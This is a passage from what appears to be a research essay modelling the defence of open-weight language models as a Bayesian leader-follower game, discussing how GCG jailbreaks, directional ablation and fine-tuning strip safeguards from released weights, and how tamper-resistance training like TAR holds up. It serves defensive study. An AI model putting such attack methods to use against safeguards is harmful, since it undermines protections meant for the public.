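Every one of these methods fixes its list of attacks during training. Let A₀ be that list and Aₜ the attacks known by year t, including those in A₀. For the released weights θ,

max over a in Aₜ of H(θ, a) ≥ max over a in A₀ of H(θ, a)

The developer minimises the right side, but the attacker gets the left.

A list of expected attacks can go out of date quickly. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Zou and colleagues published GCG days later. Arditi and colleagues' paper on directional ablation followed in 2024. Meta could not have trained Llama 2 against either published method, and anyone who kept the original weights could use both on them.

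But TAR's weakness to ablation had a different cause. Tamirisa and colleagues deliberately limited their work to fine-tuning, although the paper on ablation was already out when they published TAR in August 2024. Developers can fix this kind of gap by testing more widely, as Kuo and colleagues did. During development, Tamirisa and colleagues added new fine-tuning attacks whenever they found one that broke an early version.

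A developer can't test a model against attacks that don't exist yet, but can leave a whole family of known attacks out of training and then test the model on it. This is harder than testing on a familiar attack with different settings, and probably a better predictor of how the model will handle new attacks. Results so far are mixed. Training on perturbed activations also helped against text attacks, but protection against fine-tuning worked poorly against ablation, and protection against ablation didn't help against fine-tuning at all.

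### Uncertainty about who attacks

Even with a complete list of attacks, a developer wouldn't know who will use them or why. Game theorists represent this with a Bayesian leader-follower game. The follower has one of several types, each with its own payoffs. He knows his type, while the leader knows only the probability μ_k of each type k. She chooses

θ* = argmax over θ of Σ μ_k · U_D(θ, a_k*(θ)), where a_k*(θ) = argmax over a in A of U_k(θ, a)

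For each model she might publish, the developer works out each attacker type's best response and averages her own payoff over the types. An attacker without the hardware to retrain a model is a type for whom retraining costs too much.

In the earlier example, prompts succeeded 60% of the time against model A and 10% against model B, while retraining succeeded 70% of the time against A and 90% against B. If a share q of attackers can retrain the model and the rest can only prompt it, the average success rate is 60 + 10q percent against A and 10 + 80q percent against B. B is therefore the better choice when q is below about 71%.

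The answer changes if some types of attacker do more harm than others. If a success by someone able to retrain the model does ten times as much harm as a success by someone who only types prompts, B is better only when q is below 20%. A developer who worries mainly about a few capable attackers should therefore publish A, even if most attackers only type prompts.

Attacker types can also differ in what they observe. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a game that explicitly includes the defender's uncertainty about whether the attacker can observe her strategy. After a model's release, one type might analyse the weights while another never looks at them.

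*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) divides the leader's possible commitments into regions within which a given type keeps the same best response. Small improvements to a defence may therefore not change what an attacker does. In the earlier example, editing was worth 9.5 minus its cost and the base model was worth 7.5, so the operator keeps editing when the cost rises from 1 to 1.9 and switches to the base model only when it passes 2. With many types, these boundaries fall in different places, and the leader has to account for all of them at once. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that finding the best commitment is NP-hard.

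Estimating the probabilities is probably harder for a developer than doing the computation. Police can study years of past crimes, but there is little public data on how many people misuse open models, what they want or how skilled they are. The developer must also assign a payoff to every attack, including any that nobody has invented yet. She could add an attacker type who uses an unknown future method and guess how often it will succeed. If she guesses the same success rate for every model she might publish, the guess can affect only whether she publishes, not which model she chooses.
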